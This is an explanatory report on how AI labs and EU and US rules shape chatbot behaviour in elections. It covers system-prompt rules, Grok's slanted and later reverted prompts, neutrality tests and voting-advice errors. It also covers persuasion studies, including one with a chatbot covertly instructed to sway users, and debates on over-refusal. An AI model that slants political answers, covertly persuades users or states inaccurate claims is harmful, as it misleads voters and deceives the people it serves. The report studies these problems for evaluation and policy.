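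It is also uncertain how far the DSA explains what Meta kept in Europe. Meta still lists fact-checking partners in Turkey, Uganda and the United Arab Emirates, which are outside the EU. The company may be changing its system one region at a time, starting with the United States.

Community Notes has spread from the United States to Latin America, which suggests that American practice may be reaching at least as far as European law. It is less clear whether American politics caused this. Mantzarlis calls the end of US fact-checking a "sop" to the Trump administration, while Meta says that the notes reduce bias. If Meta ends its European fact-checking contracts in 2027 while the Commission's guidelines still recommend fact-checking, the DSA will have failed to preserve that measure even within the EU.

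## How do AI labs set election rules for their models?

An AI lab normally gives every country the same model and varies the features around it, such as the databases a chatbot searches or a banner that links to an election office. OpenAI and Anthropic followed this pattern in their plans for 2026, announcing special voting features for the United States and Brazil but none for an EU country, although the EU has the stricter election law. The US government has begun to demand political neutrality from the models it buys. One design could meet most of the EU and US demands, and the conflicts between them are mainly over refusals and disinformation.

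### Where a rule can sit

A lab can set election rules while training a model or at any step in answering a voter's question. The lab's software adds its own instructions before the question and may run the question through a filter. The model then writes an answer, sometimes after searching the web, and another filter may check the answer before the voter sees it.

| Layer | What it does for elections | Can it differ by country? |
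|---|---|---|
| Written specification | Describes how the model should behave, for example that it should not favour a party | Rarely, since one document usually guides all the training |
| Training | Turns that behaviour into habits stored in the weights, the numbers a model learns | Only if the lab maintains a second version of the model |
| System prompt | Gives the model instructions before each conversation | Easily |
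| Retrieval | Supplies current facts from the web or an official database | Easily, and election databases are usually national anyway |
| Input and output filters | Block or alter certain requests and answers | Easily |
| Provenance marks | Identify an image, recording or video as AI-generated | Yes, but a file can cross borders |
| Account rules | Ban certain uses and let the lab close accounts | Yes, through separate terms of use |

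According to *An update on our election safeguards* (2026), Anthropic uses three of these layers together to keep its model, Claude, politically neutral. In its specification, which it calls a constitution, Anthropic asks Claude to treat different political viewpoints with equal depth and rigour. During training, it rewards answers that do this. It also repeats the instruction in the system prompt for every conversation on Claude.ai.

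A rule trained into a model's weights carries over to every product that uses the model. Rules in the outer layers, such as the system prompt and banners, may not, because a business that connects its own product to a model usually writes its own system prompt and does not show the lab's banners. A regulator who tests only the lab's own app can therefore miss how the same model behaves in other products.

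The same model can also answer questions about different countries' elections differently, even if the lab has no separate rule for each country. Its training data usually contains far more English than Slovak, so it may have less information about a Slovak election.

### Grok's errors and fixes

Grok, the chatbot made by Musk's company xAI, has had the most visible problems with elections. Soon after President Biden left the 2024 race, it gave false information about ballot deadlines in nine states, including Ohio. Only paying X users had access to Grok, but people shared its false claims on other networks and the claims reached millions, according to a letter from election officials described in WHYY's *Secretaries of state urge Elon Musk to fix AI chatbot* (2024).

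Five secretaries of state, who run elections in their states, sent Musk that letter on 5 August 2024. They asked that Grok direct voters to CanIVote.org, a site run by their national association. On 21 August, X told the Minnesota Secretary of State (2024) that Grok would point people to the federal site Vote.gov. Fortune (2024) reported that the notice appeared above Grok's answers. This changed the outer layers, so the answer underneath could still be wrong. The notice is close to what the Commission recommends, and X adopted it after a request from American officials who could not fine the company.

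Grok's later problems came from its system prompt. In February 2025, users noticed an instruction in it to ignore sources saying that Musk or Trump spread misinformation. According to Fortune (2025), xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin said an employee had added the line without asking anyone, and the company removed it. Users could find the instruction only because xAI lets them read the prompt.

That summer xAI changed Grok's politics several times within days. It instructed Grok to treat subjective viewpoints from the media as biased and not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims if it could support them (Fortune (2025)). According to The Decoder's summary of a New York Times investigation, Grok said on 8 July that there were "potentially infinite" genders, but by 11 July, after another new prompt, it called that idea "subjective fluff". On 15 July xAI went back to an earlier prompt. A version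 for businesses that runs without these instructions gave much more neutral answers to the same political questions, which is good evidence that the prompt caused much of the slant.

xAI also found that Grok 4, when asked for its opinion, sometimes searched for what Musk had said and adopted his view. The company added a line requiring "independent analysis", as the programmer Simon Willison (2025) recorded.

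None of these changes required retraining. A company could change a chatbot's political slant a week before a vote and change it back afterwards, and outsiders might never know unless the prompt was public. The Commission's summary of its 2026 draft guidelines mentions a record of changes to recommender systems but not one for system prompts. Publishing a dated archive of prompts would be an easy remedy, although it would not reveal changes to filters or training.

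### What the labs promise in 2026

Three labs published fairly detailed plans before the US midterm elections.

| Lab | Voting information | Political campaigning | Fakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Official voting data in the US, live vote counts in the US and Brazil, and web links elsewhere | No mass campaign messages and no political ads | Marks on images, and a cartoon style for scenes of election interference |
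| Google | Official voting data and live results in the US, in Search and Gemini | Disclosure rules for election ads, but no stated rule for campaigns that use Gemini | Marks on AI media, and limits on misleading election images |
| Anthropic | Banners for US and Brazilian voters, and web search | Campaign content allowed, deceptive campaigns banned | No fake digital content meant to influence politics |

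All three labs get their American voting data from Democracy Works, a nonprofit that collects it with state and local officials. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), updated on 20 October, describes how ChatGPT uses this data to answer questions about registration and polling places, with links to official sources. After the polls close, ChatGPT shows vote counts from the Associated Press. Anthropic puts less into the answer and displays a banner that sends American voters to TurboVote, Democracy Works' site.

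The labs' rules differ most on campaigning. OpenAI bans "scaled campaign messaging" for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure, but lets campaign staff use ChatGPT for internal briefings, translation and everyday writing. Anthropic treats writing campaign content as a legitimate request that Claude should fulfil, and its summary of its rules doesn't include a general ban on producing such messages in bulk. A party that used ChatGPT to write 500 honest versions of a leaflet would break OpenAI's rule, but doing the same with Claude apparently wouldn't break Anthropic's.

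OpenAI's position was unclear in June. Bernard (2026) noted in *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms* that the company's formal policy still banned "any use" for political campaigning, a much broader ban than the one in its election statement.

OpenAI and Anthropic also have rules on persuasion by the models themselves. OpenAI wants ChatGPT to be objective by default and not to hide relevant facts to nudge someone, though the user can still ask it to argue for one side. Anthropic wants Claude to help people reach their own conclusions.

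OpenAI adds two kinds of mark to its images to deal with deepfakes. SynthID, which Google developed, is an invisible watermark that can survive a screenshot. C2PA is an industry standard for signed information stored with the file. It can hold more detail than the watermark but is easier to lose. OpenAI's public tool checks for both marks, though Bernard points out that a determined person can strip them. OpenAI also turns requests for images of election interference into cartoons, so that people can still make satire but viewers are less likely to mistake the images for photographs. Its 2024 rules barred chatbots that pretended to be candidates, according to a copy of OpenAI's text in California Senate papers. The current statement bans deception about where AI content came from.

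Google has changed its rule several times. In December 2023 it announced that Gemini would restrict its answers to election questions, and later extended the limits to the AI summaries in search results (Google). *AI and Elections*, a study by the American pro-democracy group States United, found that around 2 February 2026 Google's AI began to replace written answers with lists of links, apparently more often for election questions. By June, Gemini and AI Mode, Google's chat-style search, were answering such questions, while ordinary search still left out the AI summary in Bernard's quick test. In September, Richardson announced official voting data for all three. Lists of links reduce Google's risk of giving a wrong deadline, but they help a confused voter less than a correct answer would.

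The other four labs have published much less. Bernard found that Meta's 2026 election statement covered AI labels on its platforms but not safeguards for its chatbot, Meta AI, although the terms for its Llama models ban using them to create or promote disinformation. Microsoft had apparently not updated the commitments it made before the 2024 elections. The French lab Mistral had election-specific policies and some safeguards. xAI had no clear election policy, and Grok would endorse candidates when asked, according to a local newspaper that Bernard cites.

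The largest gap in the labs' published election plans is for the EU. OpenAI's 2026 statement contains no measure for an EU country beyond a general promise to improve web search, although its 2024 text linked to the EU's election site. Anthropic hopes to extend its banners to elections elsewhere but has not named any in Europe. Google wrote its September plan for Americans. The companies may have European rules that they have not announced.

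### What Washington asks for

On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), an order that allows federal agencies to buy only large language models that follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully and admit uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" requires a model not to slant answers towards "ideological dogmas", among which the order names diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). It also bars developers from deliberately building in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

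Trump's 2025 executive order on AI bought by federal agencies does not cover the chatbots that ordinary voters use, and Trump wrote in it that the government should be "hesitant to regulate" models in the private market. Vendors can satisfy the order's requirement to be open about ideological judgements by disclosing their system prompts, specifications or test results. OpenAI's rule of objectivity by default, with the user in control, already fits the order's second principle, ideological neutrality, well.

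The White House budget office (OMB) gave agencies instructions for carrying out the order in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025). Agencies must put the principles into new contracts and ask every vendor for its usage policy, a summary of how the model works, guides for users and a way to report biased answers. They had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing rules. If a vendor refuses to fix a breach, the agency can end the contract, and under the order the vendor pays for removing the system. The instructions expire in December 2027 unless OMB extends them.

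An agency may also ask for system prompts, the types of output that filters restrict and the results of bias tests. Under the OMB instructions, it may also require vendors to disclose changes they made because of rules set by any government except the US federal government. Those rules would include the EU's DSA and, on a literal reading, Californian law. Vendors only have to disclose such changes, but they will know that the agency may dislike them.

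Individual agencies have started to apply this. The Department of Energy (2026) issued its own instructions in May. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the government, went further in a March 2026 draft contract clause, which says an AI system "must not refuse" to produce output because of a company's own discretionary policies. The law firm Baker Botts explained that the clause would affect system prompts, safety filters and limits on use, which contain many election rules, but would not force a lab to retrain its model.

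The agency rewrote the clause in June after industry objected. According to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), the new draft kept the neutrality duty but would give vendors written notice and a chance to fix a breach before they owed removal costs. It also dropped the explicit reference to DEI. The law firm does not discuss what happened to the ban on refusals.

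Congress has asked AI companies for documents but has not tried to set rules for their models' output. On 13 March 2025 Jim Jordan, chair of the House Judiciary Committee, wrote to AI companies about alleged censorship pressure from the Biden administration. Engadget's *House GOP subpoenas tech companies over AI 'censorship pressure' from Biden administration* reported subpoenas to 16 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Alphabet and Meta. The subpoenas demanded five years of communications about limiting "harmful bias" and "algorithmic discrimination". They concerned a past American administration and had little to do with the EU.

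That November, Jordan subpoenaed OpenAI over its dealings with regulators in places such as the EU, the UK and Brazil (Bloomberg Government's *Key House Republican Presses OpenAI’s CEO Over Foreign Rules* (2025)). According to MLex's *US House Judiciary Chair Jordan subpoenas OpenAI's communications to foreign governments* (2025), his argument rested on ChatGPT's status as a very large online platform under the DSA, but ChatGPT did not have that status at the time.

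In March 2026 Jordan reminded OpenAI, xAI and eight other companies that the subpoenas also covered new messages. He cited reporting that Commission staff had begun using an encrypted app with self-deleting messages (House Judiciary Committee, *Chairman Jordan Probes EU Bureaucrats Hiding Efforts to Censor American Speech*, 2026).

### How labs test for neutrality

Anthropic tests each new model before launch with prompts that express views from across the political spectrum. It compares how fully and fairly the model engages with each side. A model that defended one position at length and gave the other a single sentence would get a low score. In April 2026, Opus 4.7 scored 95% and Sonnet 4.6 scored 96%. The company published the method and the questions so others can repeat the test.

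OpenAI introduced its own test of political bias in autumn 2025 and reported that GPT-5 was less biased than earlier models but still had room to improve. Both labs count a refusal to discuss a political topic against the model. Bernard doubts that refusing is a sign of bias, and suspects that the labs' choice reflects the American argument about censorship. His doubt is fair if a model refuses everyone equally, but less convincing if it writes a speech for one party and declines to write one for the other, a difference that a test needs to detect.

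Symmetry tests also have limits that neither lab can easily remove. They measure whether two answers get similar treatment, so two equally bad answers can pass. If the evidence on a question strongly favours one side, a truthful answer will look lopsided, so the two principles in Trump's order can conflict. Tests built on opposing pairs also suit the United States better than France, where 12 candidates stood for president in 2022.

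Brookings, a Washington think tank, gave seven chatbots political quizzes and found no significant shift in response to American politics except in Grok. The safeguards against taking political positions were easy to get around in all the chatbots except Gemini and Claude Sonnet 4. Quizzes are a crude measure because few voters ask a chatbot to answer multiple-choice questions. The models were also from 2025, probably before the budget office's instructions took effect.

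Anthropic also tests for misuse, separately from bias. It gave its models 300 harmful election requests and 300 legitimate ones, and Opus 4.7 responded appropriately to all 600. In longer simulated conversations, where someone builds an influence campaign step by step, Opus responded appropriately 94% of the time and Sonnet 90%. The results from the longer conversations are more useful because people who want to misuse a chatbot rarely state their plan in the first message.

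### Where EU and US demands conflict

A single design can satisfy both the EU and the US on most points. The Commission's 2024 guidelines recommend accurate answers that draw on and cite reliable sources, and American agencies may ask about features that make a model cite its sources. Both sides want companies to test their models by trying to make them misbehave. The US explicitly demands even-handedness, and the Commission's AI measures neither include nor discourage a check for party bias.

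The EU and the US also have the most power over different products. The DSA's election duties apply to services with many European users, while the American rules apply to what federal agencies buy. A lab can give those agencies a separate system prompt and separate filters, so the two sets of rules clash directly only if a rule is trained into the shared weights or the lab wants one set of rules for everyone.

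EU and US pressures on AI labs conflict most clearly over refusals. Under the Commission's draft guidelines on the AI Act, a chatbot that clearly declines to give voting advice is less likely to fall under the strict rules for high-risk systems. In the United States, the labs' own tests penalise refusals, and the GSA's first draft would have banned many of them. A model that compares candidates but will not pick one probably satisfies both sides, as long as it declines in the same way for every party.

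Refusing to write a leaflet with the wrong polling date causes no conflict between EU and American rules on disinformation, because writing it would be untruthful under the American principle too. Rules are harder to set for claims that the parties dispute, such as how much fraud an election involved. The Commission wants measures against disinformation, so a lab has to decide whose judgement of those claims to rely on. xAI's 2025 instruction to treat media viewpoints as biased does not obviously break the American principles, but in the EU, where Grok is part of X, the company could have to explain how the instruction reduces the risk to elections.

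Rules on discrimination could cause a similar problem. Companies covered by the DSA must consider harm to the right to non-discrimination, while Trump's order lists "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism" among the concepts that distort AI output. If a lab trained its model to avoid stereotypes about minority candidates, it could tell EU regulators that this reduces risk, but US officials could accuse it of ideological bias. No agency appears to have brought such a case.

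Documents about AI models' election rules may cause more friction between the EU and the US than the models themselves. OpenAI's first risk assessment under the EU's Digital Services Act, due by January 2027, should explain what the company changed to protect European elections. A US agency can ask for much the same list in order to challenge those changes.

### The same questions in Ohio and Paris

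Suppose a voter in Ohio asks ChatGPT in late October 2026 whether they can still register and which Senate candidate is better on pensions. In late February 2027, a voter in Paris asks the same questions about the French presidential election.

The same model answers both questions, and OpenAI trained it under one specification. In both places, ChatGPT should aim to be objective and avoid nudging the voter. OpenAI could add an instruction about France to the system prompt, but it has not announced one.

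When asked about voter registration in Ohio, ChatGPT can use Democracy Works data to reply that it closed on 5 October and link to the state's site. On 20 October, after Ohio's deadline, OpenAI announced that this feature was live, although it may have switched it on earlier. In Paris, ChatGPT has no such database and must search the web. French law closes registration on the sixth Friday before the vote, which is 5 March 2027 if the first round is on 11 April and 12 March if it is on 18 April. An old page about the 2022 election would give 4 March. If the first round is on 18 April, a model that relied on that page or on its training could tell someone on 8 March that they were too late when they still had four days.

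Anthropic's testing shows the same gap. When asked about the US midterms, Claude Opus searched the web 92% of the time and Claude Sonnet 95%. Anthropic published no such figure for a European election.

Neither question should trigger a filter, and OpenAI's system does not watermark text. If either voter asked for a realistic picture of police closing a polling station, ChatGPT should draw a cartoon instead, a rule OpenAI set without geographical limits. A campaign that used ChatGPT to send thousands of voters a tailored version of the pensions answer could lose its account in either country.

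For a voter in Ohio, a good answer about the candidates would set out each one's published position on pensions at similar length, link to the sources, note what is uncertain and leave the choice to the voter. This would meet the Commission's guidelines and both American principles. It is harder to do in Paris, because France publishes its official list of presidential candidates only in March. An answer given in February covers the people identified as serious contenders by the model or the pages it finds. Leaving out a minor candidate is an editorial choice that a test with opposing pairs would not detect.

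OpenAI could fix the registration problem by connecting ChatGPT to official French data, as it did with American data. If it did so because of the DSA, a federal agency could ask it to disclose the change, but the change would not affect the answers Americans get.

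## How well do chatbots handle elections, and can they sway voters?

Chatbots make mistakes about how elections work and often match voters with the wrong party. In experiments, one conversation with a chatbot can shift people's political opinions by several points on a 100-point scale. But opinions hardly changed in 2026 when researchers tried to persuade people covertly through eight weeks of everyday chatbot use. Candidates use more AI-generated material than they did in 2023, though nobody appears to have shown that such material decided an election.

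### Mistakes about how to vote

In 2023 the European non-profits AlgorithmWatch and AI Forensics found factual errors in about a third of the answers that Microsoft's Bing Chat gave about elections in Germany and Switzerland. Microsoft has since replaced Bing Chat with Copilot, so the figure is only of historical interest.

Before the European Parliament elections of June 2024, Democracy Reporting International tested Copilot, Gemini and two versions of ChatGPT with questions about ten member states in ten languages. According to the organisation's *Access or Exit Democracy?* (2025), the chatbots did especially badly on practical matters such as registration and voting procedures, and sometimes gave the wrong election date. Copilot explained how to vote by post in France, which is not possible in European elections. When asked in Turkish how to vote in the European elections, one chatbot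 explained how to vote in Turkey.

The group repeated the test before Germany's federal election of February 2025. Some answers had improved, but misleading ones were much more common in German than in English. A company that measured accuracy only in English would overestimate how well its chatbot serves most European voters.

### Advice on whom to vote for

A week before the Dutch general election of 29 October 2025, the country's data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), warned voters not to ask chatbots for voting advice. *AP warns* (2025) compared four well-known chatbots with Kieskompas and StemWijzer, two established websites that match voters with parties. The chatbots put either the far-right PVV or the left-wing alliance GroenLinks-PvdA first in more than 56% of cases, and one chatbot did so in more than 80%. Four other parties, including the Christian Democrats,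 almost never came first, even when the user's views exactly matched theirs.

Liberties, in *Should AI Tell You Who to Vote For?* (2026), ran a more controlled test before Hungary's election of 12 April 2026. It wrote five sets of opinions, each copying one party's answers to the Hungarian voting-advice tool Voksmonitor. On 23 and 24 March, researchers gave each set to the free versions of ChatGPT and Gemini, ten times asking for voting advice and ten times asking for a percentage match with each party, for a total of 200 answers. The table covers the requests for advice and the two main parties, the governing Fidesz and the opposition Tisza.

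| Chatbot | User's opinions | Answers that put the right party first | Answers that mentioned Tisza |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Fidesz | 5 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| ChatGPT | Tisza | 0 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Gemini | Fidesz | 10 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Gemini | Tisza | 1 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

Ten answers per row is a small sample, but Gemini's gap between the parties is unlikely to be due to chance. The task was also easier than advising real voters, few of whom agree with one party on everything. Half of ChatGPT's answers to the Tisza profile named the Democratic Coalition, a small party with little chance of entering parliament, as the closest match. The match percentages were also unstable. For the same Fidesz profile, ChatGPT reported a 25–35% match with the Socialists in one answer and 60–70% in another.

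Both chatbots kept discussing parties that were not standing, which suggests that they relied on outdated information about Hungarian politics. Tisza became a major party only in 2024, so much of the models' training data on Hungary probably predates its rise. If that is the cause, any new party would face the same disadvantage, even if no one at OpenAI or Google wanted to help Fidesz.

Tisza went on to win a two-thirds majority. Simon, writing for Liberties in *What Happens When AI Gives You Voting Advice?*, does not claim that the errors affected the result, but she worries about what they could do in a closer race. Liberties published its final findings in July and called for the DSA to cover general-purpose chatbots as search engines, according to MLex's *ChatGPT, Gemini need stronger electoral prompt safeguards, EU campaigners say* (2026). Six weeks later the Commission designated ChatGPT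 but not Gemini.

Real voters also ask loaded questions, which neutral test profiles leave out. EDMO's *Before and after the Hungarian elections* describes how, a few days before the vote, fact-checkers asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and Grok whom to support "if I don't want Brussels to take away" extra pension payments. A good answer has to question the claim about Brussels before comparing parties.

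Chatbots do not all lean the same way politically. In Denmark, Stephanie Brandl and her colleagues used questions from a 2022 candidate test and found that the most popular chatbots favoured certain parties and leaned to the centre or left of centre, according to the University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* (2026). In Germany, Democracy Reporting International found that chatbots covered left-wing parties' positions less fully than those of the centre-right and far right. The Danish result gives some support to American complaints about left-wing AI, but the German and Hungarian results are inconsistent with labs building the same slant into chatbots everywhere.

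### Tests for the US midterms

The LLM Election Observatory, a research project, collected chatbots' answers about the November 2026 midterms during the campaign. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026) takes five of the project's questions, such as whether fraud is likely to help decide the election and which party will win the Senate, and pairs each with ten fixed search results. Because every model gets the same results, any differences in their answers must come from the models. One set of results included an article that wrongly attributed views about the 11 September attacks to the Senate candidate Abdul El-Sayed, which tests whether a model repeats a false claim.

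This method is good for comparing models, but it cannot measure the error rate in everyday use, because live chatbots choose their own sources. *Polistemics* (2026) points out that there is also no standard audit for chatbots in elections. Each group picks its own questions and scoring, so these tests cannot show whether chatbots served Americans better than Hungarians.

### Can a conversation change a voter's mind?

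Chatbots can sway voters in experiments. On 4 December 2025, *Nature* and *Science* each published a large study of AI persuasion. In the *Nature* study, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues asked 2,306 Americans, 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles to chat with a model that argued for a leading candidate in their country's election. Before the 2024 US election, a pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale, and a pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards Trump. In Canada and Poland, the chatbots moved opposing voters by about ten points. Television advertisements often have a smaller effect (Petrova, 2025, *AI can change political opinions*). However, participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, so the results may not carry over to a real campaign (Nature Asia, 2025).

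The *Science* study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), was much larger. It tested 19 models on 76,977 British adults and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, talked for about nine minutes with a model instructed to persuade them, and rated the statement again. The most persuasive unmodified model, a March 2025 version of GPT-4o, raised the average rating 11.8 points more than in a control group. Many people may have moved a little without crossing the middle of the scale, so this does not mean that 12% changed sides. A month after talking to GPT-4o, participants still showed 36% to 42% of the immediate effect.

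Models persuaded people mainly by giving them many facts. Telling models to focus on facts and evidence made them 27% more persuasive than simply telling them to persuade. Tailoring arguments to the person added less than one point, although targeted persuasion is a common fear about AI in campaigns.

The extra facts were often wrong. When Hackenburg and colleagues told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. They estimated that a model set up for maximum persuasion would shift people's views by 15.9 points, with about 30% of its claims inaccurate. But the falsehoods do not seem to make models more persuasive. When the researchers told a model to invent information, it made more false claims and was no more convincing. "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth," David Rand, who worked on both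 studies, told Science News in *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*.

Accuracy rules would not stop a chatbot from swaying voters, because it could do so with true facts that all favour one side. Strict accuracy rules could also affect parties unequally. In the *Nature* study, chatbots arguing for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries, so even a perfect filter would remove more from the right-wing side, and American critics would probably call that censorship.

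Two further results point to limits on what rules for large companies can do. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a small open model to choose its most persuasive replies, which made it as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o from August 2024. A campaign could run such a model itself, outside any designated service. They also found that the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 one, but the share of its claims that were accurate was about 12.5 percentage points lower. Labs can replace a model several times while a paper is under review, so a score for one version is weak evidence about the next.

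### Chatbots against trained persuaders

The follow-up by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared the persuasiveness of several frontier models and humans in 18,978 text conversations. The AI beat elite competitive debaters by 4.6 points, even though the debaters had helped choose the issues and prepared for about eight hours each. Among people who first opposed a position, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human.

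The AI's main advantage was speed. It wrote almost 300 words per reply in under a second, while debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers limited it to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. Participants were also poor at spotting errors. Those who heard a larger share of false claims were hardly any more likely to think their partner had lied.

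In September 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again, five to ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. A campaign seeking votes through such conversations would therefore do best to hold them shortly before polling day.

### What happens in everyday use

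Those experiments measure what happens once a persuasive conversation takes place, but few people ordinarily ask a chatbot to argue with them about politics. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) therefore built their own chatbot and recruited 3,160 registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it from summer 2026.

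After four weeks of normal use, the researchers secretly told one group's chatbot to argue against each person's view on universal basic income (regular payments to everyone) whenever the subject could come up naturally. They chose this policy because few Americans hold firm views on it. Eight weeks later, the group had moved 0.034 standard deviations, or 0.05 points on a five-point scale. Another group used an unmodified chatbot for the same period, then had one openly persuasive conversation and moved 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much. Support for a payment of $1,500 a month shifted by 21 percentage points in this group and by 1 point in the covert group.

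The effect was small partly because the subject seldom came up. The chatbot mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of the covert group's conversations, and 40% of the group never saw it mentioned, even though the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to create openings. But people who saw the arguments more often were no more persuaded, probably because a passing remark of about 50 words is much weaker than a full argument.

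The covert group also rated the chatbot as somewhat more biased and were less willing to recommend it. A company that covertly used its chatbot to sway users would risk losing customers, and stronger attempts would be easier to notice.

The experiment probably overstates some risks and understates others. Velez and colleagues paid people to use the chatbot often, and few voters care as much about basic income as about their choice of president, so real elections should be harder to influence. But they changed only the system prompt, while a lab could train the model to be persuasive, or steer its answers on many subjects at once. Their estimate for a yes-or-no vote was also too imprecise to rule out an effect of two or three points, enough to decide a close election.

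Chatbots' influence on elections also depends on how many people ask them about politics. Up to 13% of eligible voters used conversational AI for political information during the 2024 British election, according to figures in *Polistemics*. In the last week of September 2026, Anthropic found that only 0.51% of American conversations with Claude were about elections or voting, and about 0.01% asked for a voting recommendation. These figures are compatible because someone who asks one question about a candidate may have hundreds of other conversations that year. For the few who ask for a recommendation, the quality of the advice matters more than covert persuasion, because they have invited the chatbot to influence them.

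### AI-generated material in campaigns

For *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (2026), Gueorguieva, Tran and Weber collected websites, emails and X posts from 12,977 candidates for US federal, state and local office between 2023 and 2025. Detection tools classified 7.6% of the texts and 6.1% of the images as wholly or partly AI-generated. The use of AI-generated content rose over the period, and challengers used more of it than incumbents.

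Both figures are rough. The image detector disagreed with earlier researchers' labels on about a fifth of the 340 images used to check it. It mostly missed AI images but also flagged some genuine ones. Even a few false alarms matter when only about 6% of images are flagged as AI.

Almost no candidate disclosed using AI. The researchers checked 505 of the flagged X posts by hand and found no label on any of them, from the candidate or the platform. By 2025, 26 states had banned deceptive AI election content or required labels on it, but candidates there did not use measurably less AI overall. Few of them were necessarily breaking the law, since these rules mostly cover "materially deceptive" content and not, for example, a chatbot-written paragraph about road repairs.

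In Germany, a similar share of posts from the far-right AfD's main Facebook and Instagram accounts, about 7%, contained AI-generated content before the 2025 election, according to research that Democracy Reporting International cites. Many of the images were obviously artificial, such as smiling blond families set against glowering dark-skinned men, so labels would give viewers little new information.

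Hungary's governing party, Fidesz, went much further in 2026. In *Hungary's 2026 Election*, Krekó, Demény and colleagues call its use of AI content a turning point in campaign strategy. Fidesz's heavy defeat does not prove that the content failed, because the party might have done even worse without it. In Global Voices' *Why were Russian disinformation, government propaganda and AI-generated campaigning ineffective* (2026), one Hungarian expert gave some of the credit to the opposition's habit of warning voters about stories before they appeared.

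It is also unclear whether the best-known deepfakes changed votes. A fake recording before Slovakia's 2023 election suggested that a liberal candidate was plotting to buy votes, and in January 2024 a cloned voice of President Biden told New Hampshire voters to stay at home. A candidate for mayor in Louisiana partly blamed a deepfake advertisement for his defeat. Such claims are hard to test because researchers rarely know who saw the fake or how those people would otherwise have voted. Gueorguieva and colleagues cite research suggesting that deepfakes are more likely to damage trust in elections and the media than to change opinions of a particular candidate.

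### Which safeguards does the evidence support?

After its first audit in 2024, Democracy Reporting International recommended that chatbots stop answering questions about electoral procedures and send people to official sources. Two months later, Gemini and Copilot refused more often, though not equally in every language. That summer, AlgorithmWatch and the research firm CASM Technology found that the two chatbots still blocked questions inconsistently, especially when testers reached the models through their APIs, the connections that other software uses. By October 2025, Gemini and Copilot had both stopped refusing.

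Partial refusals may even mislead users. In Hungary, ChatGPT and Gemini often said that they could not tell anyone how to vote but then ranked the parties. Simon argues that the cautious opening could make the advice seem more trustworthy.

Refusing all election questions would avoid that problem, but voters would lose a useful source of information. Luettgau and colleagues, cited by Hackenburg and colleagues, found that conversational AI increased political knowledge as effectively as people's own internet searches. The case for refusing is therefore much stronger for personal voting advice, which chatbots handle badly and tools such as StemWijzer already provide, than for questions about what a party has promised. Labs can also test for over-refusal, as Anthropic does by including legitimate election requests among its test prompts.

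Official sources are better for questions about polling dates and registration, and Democracy Reporting International wants labs to connect their chatbots to election authorities' data in the long run. The evidence for this is mostly indirect, because no published study appears to compare the same chatbot with and without such data. Providing a link is not enough, since broken or irrelevant links spoiled otherwise good answers in the 2024 audit. A 2025 NewsGuard test, cited in *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (2026), found that leading chatbots repeated claims from a Kremlin-linked network of websites in a third of answers. A chatbot that searches only approved sites would avoid most of that material but could answer fewer questions.

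Hackenburg and colleagues cite an experiment in which labeling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. Labels may still help with fake recordings, which can make people believe in events that never happened, but the experiment did not test this.

A warning about bias seems to work better than a label. DiGiuseppe and Robison asked ChatGPT to correct people's misconceptions about economics, and it persuaded them less when they were warned that it was politically biased (*Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*). But ChatGPT was arguing for the consensus view among economists, so the warning also made people less willing to accept accurate information.

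Regular outside testing could catch covert persuasion by a company, because the persuasion has to appear in the chatbot's answers. Velez and colleagues suggest independent audits that check whether chatbots' responses to the same prompts become more political. Auditors wouldn't need access to anyone's private conversations, but they would have to start well before a campaign to learn the chatbot's normal answers.

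## Does the conflict weaken other AI safety commitments?

The dispute has so far done little visible damage to AI labs' commitments on cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control, and some of these grew stronger during it. Commitments on persuasion, marking AI content and giving researchers access to data are more vulnerable to the dispute because they affect what people say and read. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a severe risk in April 2025, but no public evidence shows that politics was the reason. A year later, the company covered persuasion again in a document written partly to meet EU rules.

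### The Code of Practice and its signatories

The AI Act sets duties for companies that make general-purpose models, the kind that chatbots run on. On 10 July 2025 the European Commission published a voluntary code that these companies can follow to show they comply. Those that sign have less paperwork and more legal certainty than those that prove compliance in their own way, according to the Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025).

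The Code has chapters on transparency and copyright for all these companies, and one on safety and security for makers of the most advanced models, which carry what the AI Act calls systemic risk. The Act uses that term for large-scale harm from highly capable models, while the DSA uses it for harm from very large services. The experts who led the drafting assumed that the safety chapter would apply to between 5 and 15 companies, according to their statement published with the Future of Life Institute's online edition, *Safety & Security Chapter*.

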